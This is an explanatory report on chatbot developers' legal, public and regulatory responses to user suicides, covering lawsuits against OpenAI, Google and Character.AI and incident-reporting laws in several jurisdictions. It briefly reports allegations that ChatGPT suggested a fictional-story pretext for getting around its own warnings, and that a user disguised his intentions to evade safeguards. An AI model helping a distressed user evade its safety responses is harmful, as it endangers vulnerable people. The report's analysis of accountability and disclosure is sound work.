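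Google responded similarly in March 2026, when the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a user of its chatbot Gemini, sued the company. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google sent its sympathies, conceded that "AI models are not perfect" and added that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. OpenAI made a nearly identical concession in its October reply to the state attorneys general, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

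| Statement | Condolence | Admission of failure | Facts about the case | Promised changes | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, October 2024 | To the family of an unnamed user | None | None | Better detection; a time-spent notice | None |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | By email; the post named nobody | Safeguards can weaken in long chats; classifiers missed content | None | Parental controls; trusted contacts; easier access to emergency services | None |
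| OpenAI, November 2025 (post and court filing) | To the Raines by name | None | Earlier suicidal thoughts; over 100 referrals to help | General improvement | The user's breach of its terms; people who he said had ignored him |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | To everyone affected | None | None | A trusted contact for adults; tests with long simulated conversations | None |
| Google, March 2026 | To the Gavalas family | Models "are not perfect" | Gemini said that it was an AI and gave a hotline many times | General improvement | None |
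| OpenAI, October 2026 | None reported | "No system can be perfect" | None | Further safeguards, developed with experts | None; it asked for policies covering the whole industry |

The August 2025 post is the most candid of the six, but OpenAI did not connect its admission to any particular person. Three months later, the company discussed one person in detail and gave only facts that helped its case. OpenAI has not said in any of these statements whether the weakness it described in August affected the boy whose parents sued the day the post appeared.

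Google and OpenAI both cited how often their chatbots had referred the user to help, but that count leaves out every other reply. Fortune (2026) reported that Jay Edelson, who represents both the Raine and Gavalas families, attacked Google's remark about imperfect models. His irritation is understandable, since every product is imperfect and Google neither admitted nor denied a fault by saying so. Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims* noted that Google did not address the alleged failure of its escalation procedures.

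Google had only just received the complaint and may not have known what had happened. Early findings are often wrong, and a company that later corrects itself looks evasive even if it was honest both times. But a company can say that it doesn't know yet. Its first statement could confirm that it has found the account and preserved the records, and name the questions it is investigating. The statement could also give a date for the next update, which none of the six did.

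### What suicide-reporting guidelines allow a company to say

News outlets quote company statements, so a company should follow the guidelines that reporters use. The World Health Organization's *Preventing Suicide: A Resource for Media Professionals* (2023) advises against describing the method or the place, publishing a suicide note, or attributing a death to a single cause. It also recommends telling readers where to get help.

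The main worry about public statements is that other people may imitate the death. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) pooled earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13 per cent after media reports of a celebrity's death by suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30 per cent. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect. These figures may overstate the danger here, because few of the people in the chatbot lawsuits were famous when they died, but a lonely teenager could well identify more with Adam Raine than with a film star.

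If a family quotes selectively from a conversation, the developer should not respond by publishing the rest, even if it believes the rest would help its case. It also should not describe how a user got around a safeguard. The advice against attributing a suicide to a single cause applies to denials too. If a company says its chatbot did not cause a death and then lists the person's earlier suicidal thoughts, many readers will conclude that illness was the whole explanation. It would be more accurate to say that suicide usually has several causes and that the company is examining whether its product was one of them.

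The guidelines don't justify silence about the product. With the family's agreement, a company can still disclose which version of the model the person used, whether a classifier flagged the conversations, whether any employee read them, and when the company learned of the death.

### What hospitals learned from telling patients early

Hospitals used to respond to injured patients much as companies respond to these lawsuits, by saying little and defending every claim. In 2001, under Richard Boothman, a former malpractice defence lawyer, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients promptly about unexpected injuries and investigating them. If reviewers decide the care was unreasonable, the hospital explains what went wrong, apologises and offers compensation without waiting for a suit. If they find the care reasonable, the hospital explains why and defends its staff in court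 if necessary. In both cases, the findings go to the people who work on preventing future injuries.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares the years before and after this change. New claims fell 36 per cent, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, and the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. Candour clearly did not ruin the hospitals, but it is less clear whether it produced the savings, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study and there was no comparison group.

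In a later study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with similar hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and most other outcomes did not change significantly. Liability did not get worse at any of them. This result is more modest than Michigan's and probably a better guide to what another institution should expect.

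Disclosure might work because it can give people some of what they sue for. In *Why do people sue doctors?*, Vincent, Young and Phillips (1994) surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action. Many wanted an explanation and an assurance that the same thing would not happen to someone else, as well as money. Hospitals and AI developers can provide both without a trial, and only the developer can explain its own logs.

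Other differences also weaken the comparison with medicine. A hospital normally knows that its patient has been injured, while a chatbot developer often learns of a death from a reporter or a lawyer. Reviewers can judge a doctor's decision against recognized standards of care, but few such standards exist for chatbot developers. The link between a conversation and a suicide is also much harder to establish than the link between a wrong dose and an injury. Finally, Michigan law requires patients to give notice about six months before they sue, which gives the hospital time to investigate and make an offer. OpenAI and Google had no comparable notice period.

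Disclosure can also prompt lawsuits. Most people injured by medical care never sue, often because they don't know that anyone made a mistake. In *Disclosure Of Medical Injury To Patients*, Studdert and colleagues (2007) modelled the effect of telling them and concluded that litigation was more likely to increase than decrease. The Michigan figures cast doubt on that forecast for hospitals, but it may be more accurate for chatbots, since many bereaved families don't know that their relative confided in one.

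To a developer, the most important difference is probably scale. A surgeon who admits a mistake is talking about one operation, but if OpenAI admits that a version of GPT-4o mishandled a particular kind of message, every plaintiff whose relative used that version can cite the admission. That gives a developer reason to be precise about dates, versions and the limits of what it has found, but little reason to withhold the findings from the family, who will probably get them through the court eventually.

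These studies measured claims and costs, not how families fared after a suicide. The argument that parents deserve to know what a product said to their child does not depend on whether telling them saves money.

### When an apology or a fix becomes evidence

Lawyers often advise clients to stay silent after an accident, because a jury may take an apology as an admission of fault. Most American states now have apology statutes, which keep certain expressions of regret out of evidence, but many apply only to health-care providers. California's statute, section 1160 of its Evidence Code, isn't limited to them, but it protects only expressions of sympathy made to the injured person or the family. If a company wrote to a user's parents, "We are sorry for your loss. Our classifier missed his messages", the first sentence would normally stay out of a trial, but the second would not. A condolence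 posted on X may not be protected, because it addresses the public.

These statutes may not achieve much. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examined claims against doctors in one speciality. It found that apology laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, and made little difference for surgeons. A plausible explanation is that patients learn from an apology about a mistake they would not otherwise have discovered, and can then look for other evidence of it. Michigan passed its apology statute only in 2011, a decade after the university's programme began, so the programme's early results did not depend on such protection.

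A developer that wants to tell a family more can do so in settlement talks. Section 1152 of the California code does not allow offers of money made in compromise "or from humanitarian motives", or statements made while negotiating them, to be used to prove liability. That could allow a frank conversation before anyone files a complaint. The family should have its own lawyer there, because the same protection limits how the family can use anything the company admits.

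A company may also worry that improving its product will look like an admission that the old version was defective. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, nobody may prove negligence, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning with evidence of a later measure that would have made the harm less likely. A court can still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. OpenAI, for example, announced parental controls in August 2025 and introduced them in September. If it argued that such controls were not feasible earlier, a plaintiff could cite that short interval to argue that they were.

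California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 excludes later precautions as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and the state's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this exclusion does not apply to strict liability. Ault blamed a crash on his vehicle's aluminium gearbox, and the manufacturer switched to malleable iron three years after the accident. The court let the jury hear about the switch. It reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a dangerous part in its vehicles just to stop one plaintiff from mentioning the repair.

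Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects what evidence a jury can hear. If the San Francisco court treats it as a product, families pursuing strict liability claims can probably tell the jury about safeguards OpenAI added later. If the court treats it as a service, section 1151 of California's Evidence Code would restrict that evidence in their negligence claims. Federal courts generally apply Federal Rule of Evidence 407 instead, so the wrongful-death case before Judge Seeborg could face different limits from similar cases in state court.

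Both rules also protect only measures taken after the harm in question. A safeguard introduced in September 2025 came after Raine's death but before the deaths of some later users, so lawyers in those later cases can ask why it failed or did not go further. They can also use OpenAI's August 2025 admission about long conversations as evidence of what the company knew from that day on. But if OpenAI had withheld the admission, it would still have known about the weakness, its internal documents would probably have shown that, and users would have had less reason to be careful. *Ault*'s reasoning applies here too, since delaying a fix exposes more people to harm and the company to more claims.

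### Giving the family the conversations

Some families find the conversations on a phone or laptop. Others know only that an account existed, and have to ask the company.

Most US states have adopted a version of a model statute on digital assets, under which the person administering an estate can obtain the contents of the dead person's electronic communications if that person had consented or a court orders it. Few people, and hardly any teenagers, leave instructions giving that consent. The administrator can generally access other digital files unless the user had objected. Legislators wrote these rules with emails and messages between people in mind, and it is unsettled whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as an electronic communication or as another kind of file.

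Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more generous to the family in a similar case in 2018. The parents of a 15-year-old girl wanted to read her Facebook messages to learn whether she had died by suicide. The court ruled that they had inherited her contract with Facebook, including access to the account, much as they would have inherited letters or a diary.

Privacy is still a serious objection to giving the family the chat record. Sophie Rottenberg, who was an adult, told ChatGPT things she had hidden from her parents. Other users will have written about their sexuality, abuse at home or a friend's secrets. A parent who asks for the record could be the person the child feared. But the family may be the only people motivated to find out what happened, and a company that holds the only copy has an obvious conflict of interest when it cites a dead user's privacy.

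A workable policy would treat requests for the chat record differently depending on who makes them. As soon as a family makes contact, the developer can tell them whether it has preserved the account and what documents it needs, without revealing any of the conversations. If the user who died was a child, the developer could by default give the record to the parents, after checking for signs that they abused the child. For an adult, it could follow any instructions the user left, then release the safety-relevant exchanges to the estate's administrator and leave disputes over the rest to a probate court. It should remove other people's secrets where it can. It should also warn the family before they open the file and offer a clinician's help, because some parents will be reading their child's last messages for the first time.

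Once a suit begins, the family's lawyers can ask the court to order the company to hand over the user's conversations, but the family itself may still not get to read them. Megan Garcia's lawyers could read her son's last messages, while a trade-secret claim kept them from her. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, alleges that OpenAI declined to provide his full conversations. The account was his, so her estate could not simply rely on having inherited it.

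In April 2026, a California court acted quickly for another plaintiff who was not the account holder. She had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that Judge Harold Kahn, at an emergency hearing on 13 April, told OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of the man's chat logs by 17 April and to keep his account locked until at least 6 May. The judge had a reason for haste that a wrongful-death case lacks, because the user was alive and she feared that he would return to ChatGPT to plan violence. But the order shows that OpenAI can be required to produce an account's conversations in four days, even when the user is alive and has privacy interests. A dead user's privacy is therefore unlikely to be a strong reason to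 refuse a family's lawyers for months.

A company can give chat transcripts to the lawyers in a lawsuit without making them public. California courts can seal a record only if an overriding interest outweighs the public's right to see it and no less restrictive measure would protect that interest. OpenAI filed the Raine transcripts under seal and limited the sensitive evidence it quoted in public, which protected both the family's privacy and other readers. But it also used a favourable count from those transcripts in its public defence. A company that relies on a number from a sealed record should at least publish how it counted, because the public cannot otherwise assess the number.

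### Defending the case

OpenAI's most contested argument is that Raine broke its rules. Its terms of use prohibited people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers said he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings. Edelson replied that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else" (Claims Journal, 2025) and that Raine had used ChatGPT as its makers had programmed it to work.

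OpenAI has a point about disguised questions. If a user says a question is for a story, the model has less reason to refuse, and a developer should be able to show that the model lacked information. The argument about the terms is weaker. A manufacturer generally remains responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, although a jury may reduce the damages. OpenAI plainly foresaw that suicidal people would use ChatGPT, because by its own account it had trained its models to respond to them since early 2023. The family's lawyers also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext of writing a story. In California, minors can usually cancel their contracts, and a minor's heirs can do so if the minor dies.

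A defendant in California has to plead a defence such as misuse or risk losing it, but it can answer the allegations in an ordinary complaint with a general denial. OpenAI was therefore only partly right when it said in November that, as a defendant, it was "required to respond to the specific and serious allegations". It could choose how much of a dead teenager's history to include. Its lawyers may have thought that a bare denial would leave the family's version unchallenged in the press for a year or more, which is probably right. The drawback is that the company's longest public account of Adam Raine is a list of reasons why it was not to blame.

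OpenAI's reported request for memorial records was harder to defend. Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had asked Raine's family for eulogies, photographs and videos from memorial services, and lists of attendees. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". Such a request has a conventional legal purpose. In a wrongful-death case, the defendant can investigate the parents' relationship with their child, because its loss is part of what they claim, and friends at a service might know about other pressures in the child's life. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of people who knew Raine well and questioned a few of them. A guestbook also identifies neighbours and classmates who only came to mourn, and who may now worry about being subpoenaed.

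OpenAI later promised to seek only information relevant to the case. Relevance is a low threshold in American litigation, and the memorial records might meet it. A more useful internal rule would require a senior executive outside the legal department to approve any request involving a funeral, siblings or the family's medical history, after seeing what narrower request the lawyers had considered.

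### What the settlements leave out

Character Technologies, its founders and Google settled Garcia's suit and four others, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings and no details of the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the Florida court closed Garcia's case in January and allowed 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The final dismissal did not come until October.

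Both sides had good reasons to settle. The families avoided years of litigation, including questioning about their children, and the risk of losing at trial or on appeal, while the defendants avoided a verdict that other plaintiffs could build on. About a week after the agreement became public, Character Technologies and the families' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. Fifteen months earlier, the same firm had accused the company of a dangerously defective design. The firm may have been sincere, since the company had by then stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters, but outsiders can't tell whether the settlement required the praise.

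Outsiders also cannot tell how much was paid, whether the agreements required changes to the product, what the families may say about the conversations, or what the evidence showed about the chatbot's part in any death. Confidentiality clauses differ in which of these things they keep secret. *Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Medical Malpractice Settlements by a Large Academic Health Care System* (Sage, Jablonski and Thomas, 2015) examined 124 malpractice settlements at the University of Texas system, 110 of which contained a confidentiality clause. All 110 clauses covered the terms and the amount, but nearly half also barred disclosure of the facts of the claim, and about a quarter barred reports to regulators.

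Keeping a settlement amount private is easy to justify because it protects a bereaved family from unwelcome attention without harming other users. It is harder to justify hiding how a safeguard failed, since other developers could then repeat the mistake. Florida law makes any part of an agreement unenforceable if it conceals a "public hazard", meaning something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. But showing that a chatbot meets that definition would require the kind of proof that a settlement avoids. A developer could voluntarily limit confidentiality to the money and the family's private information, and publish an agreed technical account of what failed.

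### Safety claims and the state suits

Private settlements do not bind state governments, and by 2026 several states were examining what OpenAI had told the public. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed the company over users' safety, days after it filed to go public. Florida had already sued that month. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued on 14 October, each in its own courts.

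According to Bernard and Hendrix, the primary charge in the October complaints is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Under consumer-protection law, a state generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable people. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. A company can therefore lose to a state over its advertising even if it defeats every wrongful-death claim.

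The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a two-word paragraph, "Not so", footnoted to OpenAI's web page for parents. It also cites a LinkedIn post about ChatGPT keeping teenagers safe by default, and advertisements that did not mention that ChatGPT could be wrong. The October complaints range more widely, treating the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research as part of a false appearance of safety. If courts accept that reasoning, a promise that a company makes in a blog post after a death and does not keep could become evidence of deception.

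OpenAI denies that it misled anyone, and it has a reasonable point about timing. In August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all of the states' allegations might concern earlier events. The states reply that nobody has shown that the new version is less dangerous. Shortly before the suits, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, had said that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended. The stakes are high, judging by the $18 billion settlement Meta agreed to in August, which resolved claims by nearly every state over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram.

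OpenAI responded to the October suits by describing its protections for young people as "industry-leading". This was an odd reply to an accusation of making unsupported safety claims, because OpenAI did not say which protections it had compared with which competitors. The description may be true, but it would not show that the protections keep children safe, since several companies in the industry face lawsuits over children's deaths.

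A company can make a more limited claim and give the evidence for it. OpenAI came closer to this in August 2025, when it wrote that GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 per cent compared with GPT-4o. Someone with access to both models could check that figure. But the post did not give the starting rate. A 25 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 40 bad responses in every 100 emergencies to 30, or from four to three. A parent deciding whether to let a depressed teenager use ChatGPT would need to know which was closer to the truth.

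## Reporting the incident to authorities and shared databases

OpenAI almost certainly had no duty to report the death of the Raines' son to an American regulator when it learned of it in 2025, though it has answered the family's allegations in court and in public posts. Legislators have since passed several laws about AI incidents and companion chatbots, but developers in the United States generally still don't have to tell the state about a suicide linked to their product. The clearest duty to report a single death comes from the European Union, and it depends on the size of the underlying model, regardless of how much people confide in it.

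### Companion-chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. The law defines these as AI systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes. People use ChatGPT for more than productivity, so a court would probably treat it as a companion chatbot.

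A company that offers such a chatbot in California may not let it talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details on its website. From July 2027, companies must also send yearly figures to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

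The yearly report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols. It must not identify any user, and the office posts the data online. The report would not show whether a user had died. The referral count is also hard to interpret, since a high number could mean many distressed users, an oversensitive classifier or just a popular product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If each of those had been a formal notification, he alone would have added over 100 to the total. Users whose warnings the chatbot missed every time would not be counted.

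An earlier draft of California's law would have produced more useful data. It would have required operators to count how often suicidal thoughts came up, "whether expressed by the user or prompted by the chatbot", and to submit to regular outside audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law also names no agency to enforce the yearly report. A private plaintiff would have to show that a missing report had injured them, which is hard to imagine, but the attorney general could probably enforce the requirement through California's general law against unlawful business practices.

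California's main addition in 2026 was Adam's Law, named after Raine and signed on 10 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has a rule about individual incidents that covers only children. From July 2027, an operator that knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with its chatbot must notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

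The law's phrase "based on" is ambiguous. It could mean that the operator learned of the death from the conversations, which would exclude nearly every known case, because companies have usually heard from lawyers or reporters. It could also mean that the conversations led to the death. An operator would then have to settle causation, the hardest question in the investigation, before it had any duty to keep the evidence. An operator that already places a hold on the account after any credible report can ignore the ambiguity, but the minimum the law requires it to keep doesn't include classifier scores, model versions or saved memory.

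Adam's Law also requires operators that admit children to let third parties report child-safety incidents to them, and it requires the attorney general to open a channel for consumer complaints by January 2028. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes an incident reporting mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General". This overstates the law, which doesn't require operators to pass on the reports they receive. A June draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), would have let people who used a company's channel see other reports made through it, but legislators dropped that provision.

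Oregon and Washington also passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that broadly follow SB 243. They require crisis protocols and yearly referral counts, but not reports of individual deaths. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a crisis protocol and sets fines of up to $15,000 a day, but doesn't require any reporting.

### Frontier-model laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports of individual incidents. Both apply to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, including those behind ChatGPT. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.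 Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York amended the act to match California's law more closely and put the Department of Financial Services in charge of rules and enforcement.

These laws mostly cover disasters. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a crime the model commits autonomously, or loss of control. A suicide after months of conversation doesn't qualify, because it is a single death and involves none of these three things. Even 51 suicides linked to the same model probably wouldn't qualify, because they would be separate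 incidents.

One category of incident in SB 53, "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, could in theory cover a single death. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so a family's lawyer could argue that a chatbot was out of control if its replies broke its developer's own rules. The argument seems weak, because the legislature was concerned with systems that act on their own or evade oversight, and a developer can switch off a badly behaved chatbot at any time.

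Under the section of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer files a short report giving the date, why the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and that companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions legislators see. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature a yearly summary.

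The 50-person threshold also affects employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law's protections for people who report dangers are tied largely to catastrophic risk. An engineer who reported a company's mishandling of a single suicide to the state would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected legal violations.

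### The European Union's duty for large models

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including a single death. The word "indirectly" matters for suicide because the person's own act always comes between the chatbot and the death. The European Commission's guidance on reporting these incidents was still a draft in late 2025. The draft gave the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI system's mistaken analysis, so it did not treat an intervening human decision as breaking the causal link.

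Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and gives them at most 10 days after learning of a death. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing and exam marking, but not general-purpose chatbots. AI in some regulated products also counts as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, also sends reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of national authorities when the provider of the high-risk system also built the underlying model.

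For a death linked to a chatbot, Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters far more than the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Providers of these models must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", whether or not the product is high-risk. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The delays for high-risk systems do not affect it. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that place models on its market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

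The general-purpose code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories commit to send an initial report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, update it at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the code, they should also look for incidents in police and media reports rather than wait for families to contact them.

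The case for reporting a single suicide under Article 55 seems stronger than the case against, because the article uses the term "serious incident" without qualification and the Act's definition of that term starts with one person's death. A developer could still object that Article 55 belongs to a set of duties about systemic risk, which the Act defines in terms of large-scale effects. A recital also refers to a model that "causes" a serious incident, which is narrower than the definition's "indirectly leads to". No court has decided whether the duty covers a single suicide.

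The early disputes over these rules have been about incidents other than self-harm or suicide. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. In October, Euronews described lab incidents as the rules' first enforcement test (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether any company has reported a suicide under Article 55, because the AI Office has to keep such reports confidential.

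The size threshold also exempts the maker of a companion app built on a small model from Article 55, even if people in Europe have their most intimate conversations with the app.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

At the start of 2026, none of these countries had a law written specifically for reporting deaths linked to chatbots. Canada's proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025. Canadian product-safety law requires companies to report dangerous incidents to Health Canada within two days, but it covers "consumer products" and was written with physical goods in mind.

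In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information from a regulated service when a coroner is investigating a child's death. Coroners can also publish a report on how to prevent similar deaths, and the recipient has 56 days to respond. In 2022, a coroner found that social media content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, and sent such a report to several platforms. No American law on chatbots provides for an independent official to make this judgment. But the finding came almost five years after Molly's death, and a developer can't wait that long to fix a broken safeguard.

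Australia may already have the strictest reporting rule, under a consumer law much older than chatbots. A supplier of consumer goods must notify the government within two days of learning of a death if it thinks its goods may have caused the death, or if it learns that someone else thinks so. A family's letter or lawsuit would be enough to require a report, unless the connection was clearly absent or very unlikely. The law's definition of "goods" includes computer software, but whether that covers a chatbot running on a remote server is untested, a question similar to the product-or-service dispute in San Francisco. The maximum fine for a company is only 16,650 Australian dollars, so the rule's effect would depend on companies' willingness to comply.

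### The duties compared

The table assumes a general-purpose chatbot built by a large developer.

| Law | Must the developer report one adult's death? | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Yearly, from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Posted online | Private suits: actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
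| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | No | A child's death or serious self-harm | As soon as practicable, from July 2027 | A parent | None | $5,000 per child if negligent; $15,000 if intentional |
| New York companion law | No | None | None | None | None | $15,000 a day for other breaches |
| California SB 53 | No | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly summary only | $1 million per violation |
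| New York RAISE Act | No | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | No routine publication of individual reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, unless the chatbot is high-risk | Serious incident | 10 days for a death, from December 2027 or August 2028 | AI Office or national authority | Confidential | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
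| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Probably, for the largest models | Serious incident | 10 days for a death | AI Office | Confidential | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Canada, product safety | Probably not | Dangerous incident with a consumer product | 2 days; full report in 10 | Health Canada | Mostly confidential | Fines, if the law applies |
| UK Online Safety Act | No | Ofcom's demand after a child's death | Set by Ofcom | Ofcom, for the coroner | Coroner may publish a report | £18 million or 10% of turnover |
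| Australia, consumer law | Possibly | Someone thinks that goods may have caused a death | 2 days | Government minister | Confidential | 16,650 Australian dollars |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the penalties under the two frontier laws. New York's legislators cut the RAISE Act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million before it took effect. According to IRMI, the act gives families no right to sue, so only the state can seek these penalties.

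A hypothetical case shows how much these answers differ. Suppose a man in San Diego and a woman in Lyon, both adults, talk to the same version of a large model through the summer of 2027. Both tell it they are planning suicide, it never refers either of them to a crisis service, and both die in September. Their families write to the developer on 1 October, and its reviewers find much the same failure in both records.

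The developer doesn't have to report the man's death to any California agency. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to the death, and Adam's Law covers only children. The developer will send its 2027 referral figures to the Office of Suicide Prevention in 2028, but the chatbot never referred him to anyone, so the figures will leave out his conversations, along with any others in which it failed to make a referral.

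Article 73 doesn't apply to the case of the woman in Lyon. If the developer has signed the code and accepts that Article 55 covers a single death, it must send the AI Office an initial report by 11 October. The report should explain the model's failure, and an honest explanation would mention that the same failure occurred in San Diego. The AI Office could therefore learn of the Californian's death before any official in Sacramento does, and would have to keep the information confidential.

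If the San Diego user had been 16, the developer would also have had to keep his conversations for three years and notify a parent. In this example, a parent had told the developer about the incident.

### Reporting duties for medicines and other products

Companies in some other industries have long had to report possible harm before they know the cause. In the United States, a medical device maker has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about information reasonably suggesting that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death. It has five working days if urgent action is needed to protect others. Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected event in someone who took their product, whether or not they think the drug caused it.

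Makers of consumer products must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerously defective, though they can usually spend up to ten working days investigating first. They must also report lawsuits to the commission if at least three suits over death or grievous injury from the same model of product end in settlements or plaintiffs' victories within a set two-year period, even if every settlement is confidential. Character Technologies and its co-defendants have settled five suits, but not all of them concerned deaths, and an app may not be a consumer product under that law. A similar rule for chatbots would require developers to report a cluster of settlements to a regulator without anyone having to prove a defect.

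Companies worry that a report will look like an admission of liability. The FDA's device rule and the Australian consumer law both specify that it is not one. No American chatbot law offers this protection for a voluntary report of a single death, so a company's lawyers have a decent reason to advise against making one.

Drug reporting also shows that reports alone prove little about whether a product caused harm. In 2020, after years of reports of suicides and other psychiatric harm among people taking the asthma drug montelukast, the FDA required its strongest warning, although its own observational study had not found a significantly higher risk. Reports also led the FDA to review suicidal thoughts among people taking GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy. The agency said in January 2024 that it had found no evidence of a causal link, and two years later it asked the makers of the weight-loss versions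 to remove an existing warning about suicide. In both cases the reports pointed to a possible risk, but the agency needed trials or large patient records to judge it. Chatbot reports would have the same limitation, and there are far fewer studies to check them against.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

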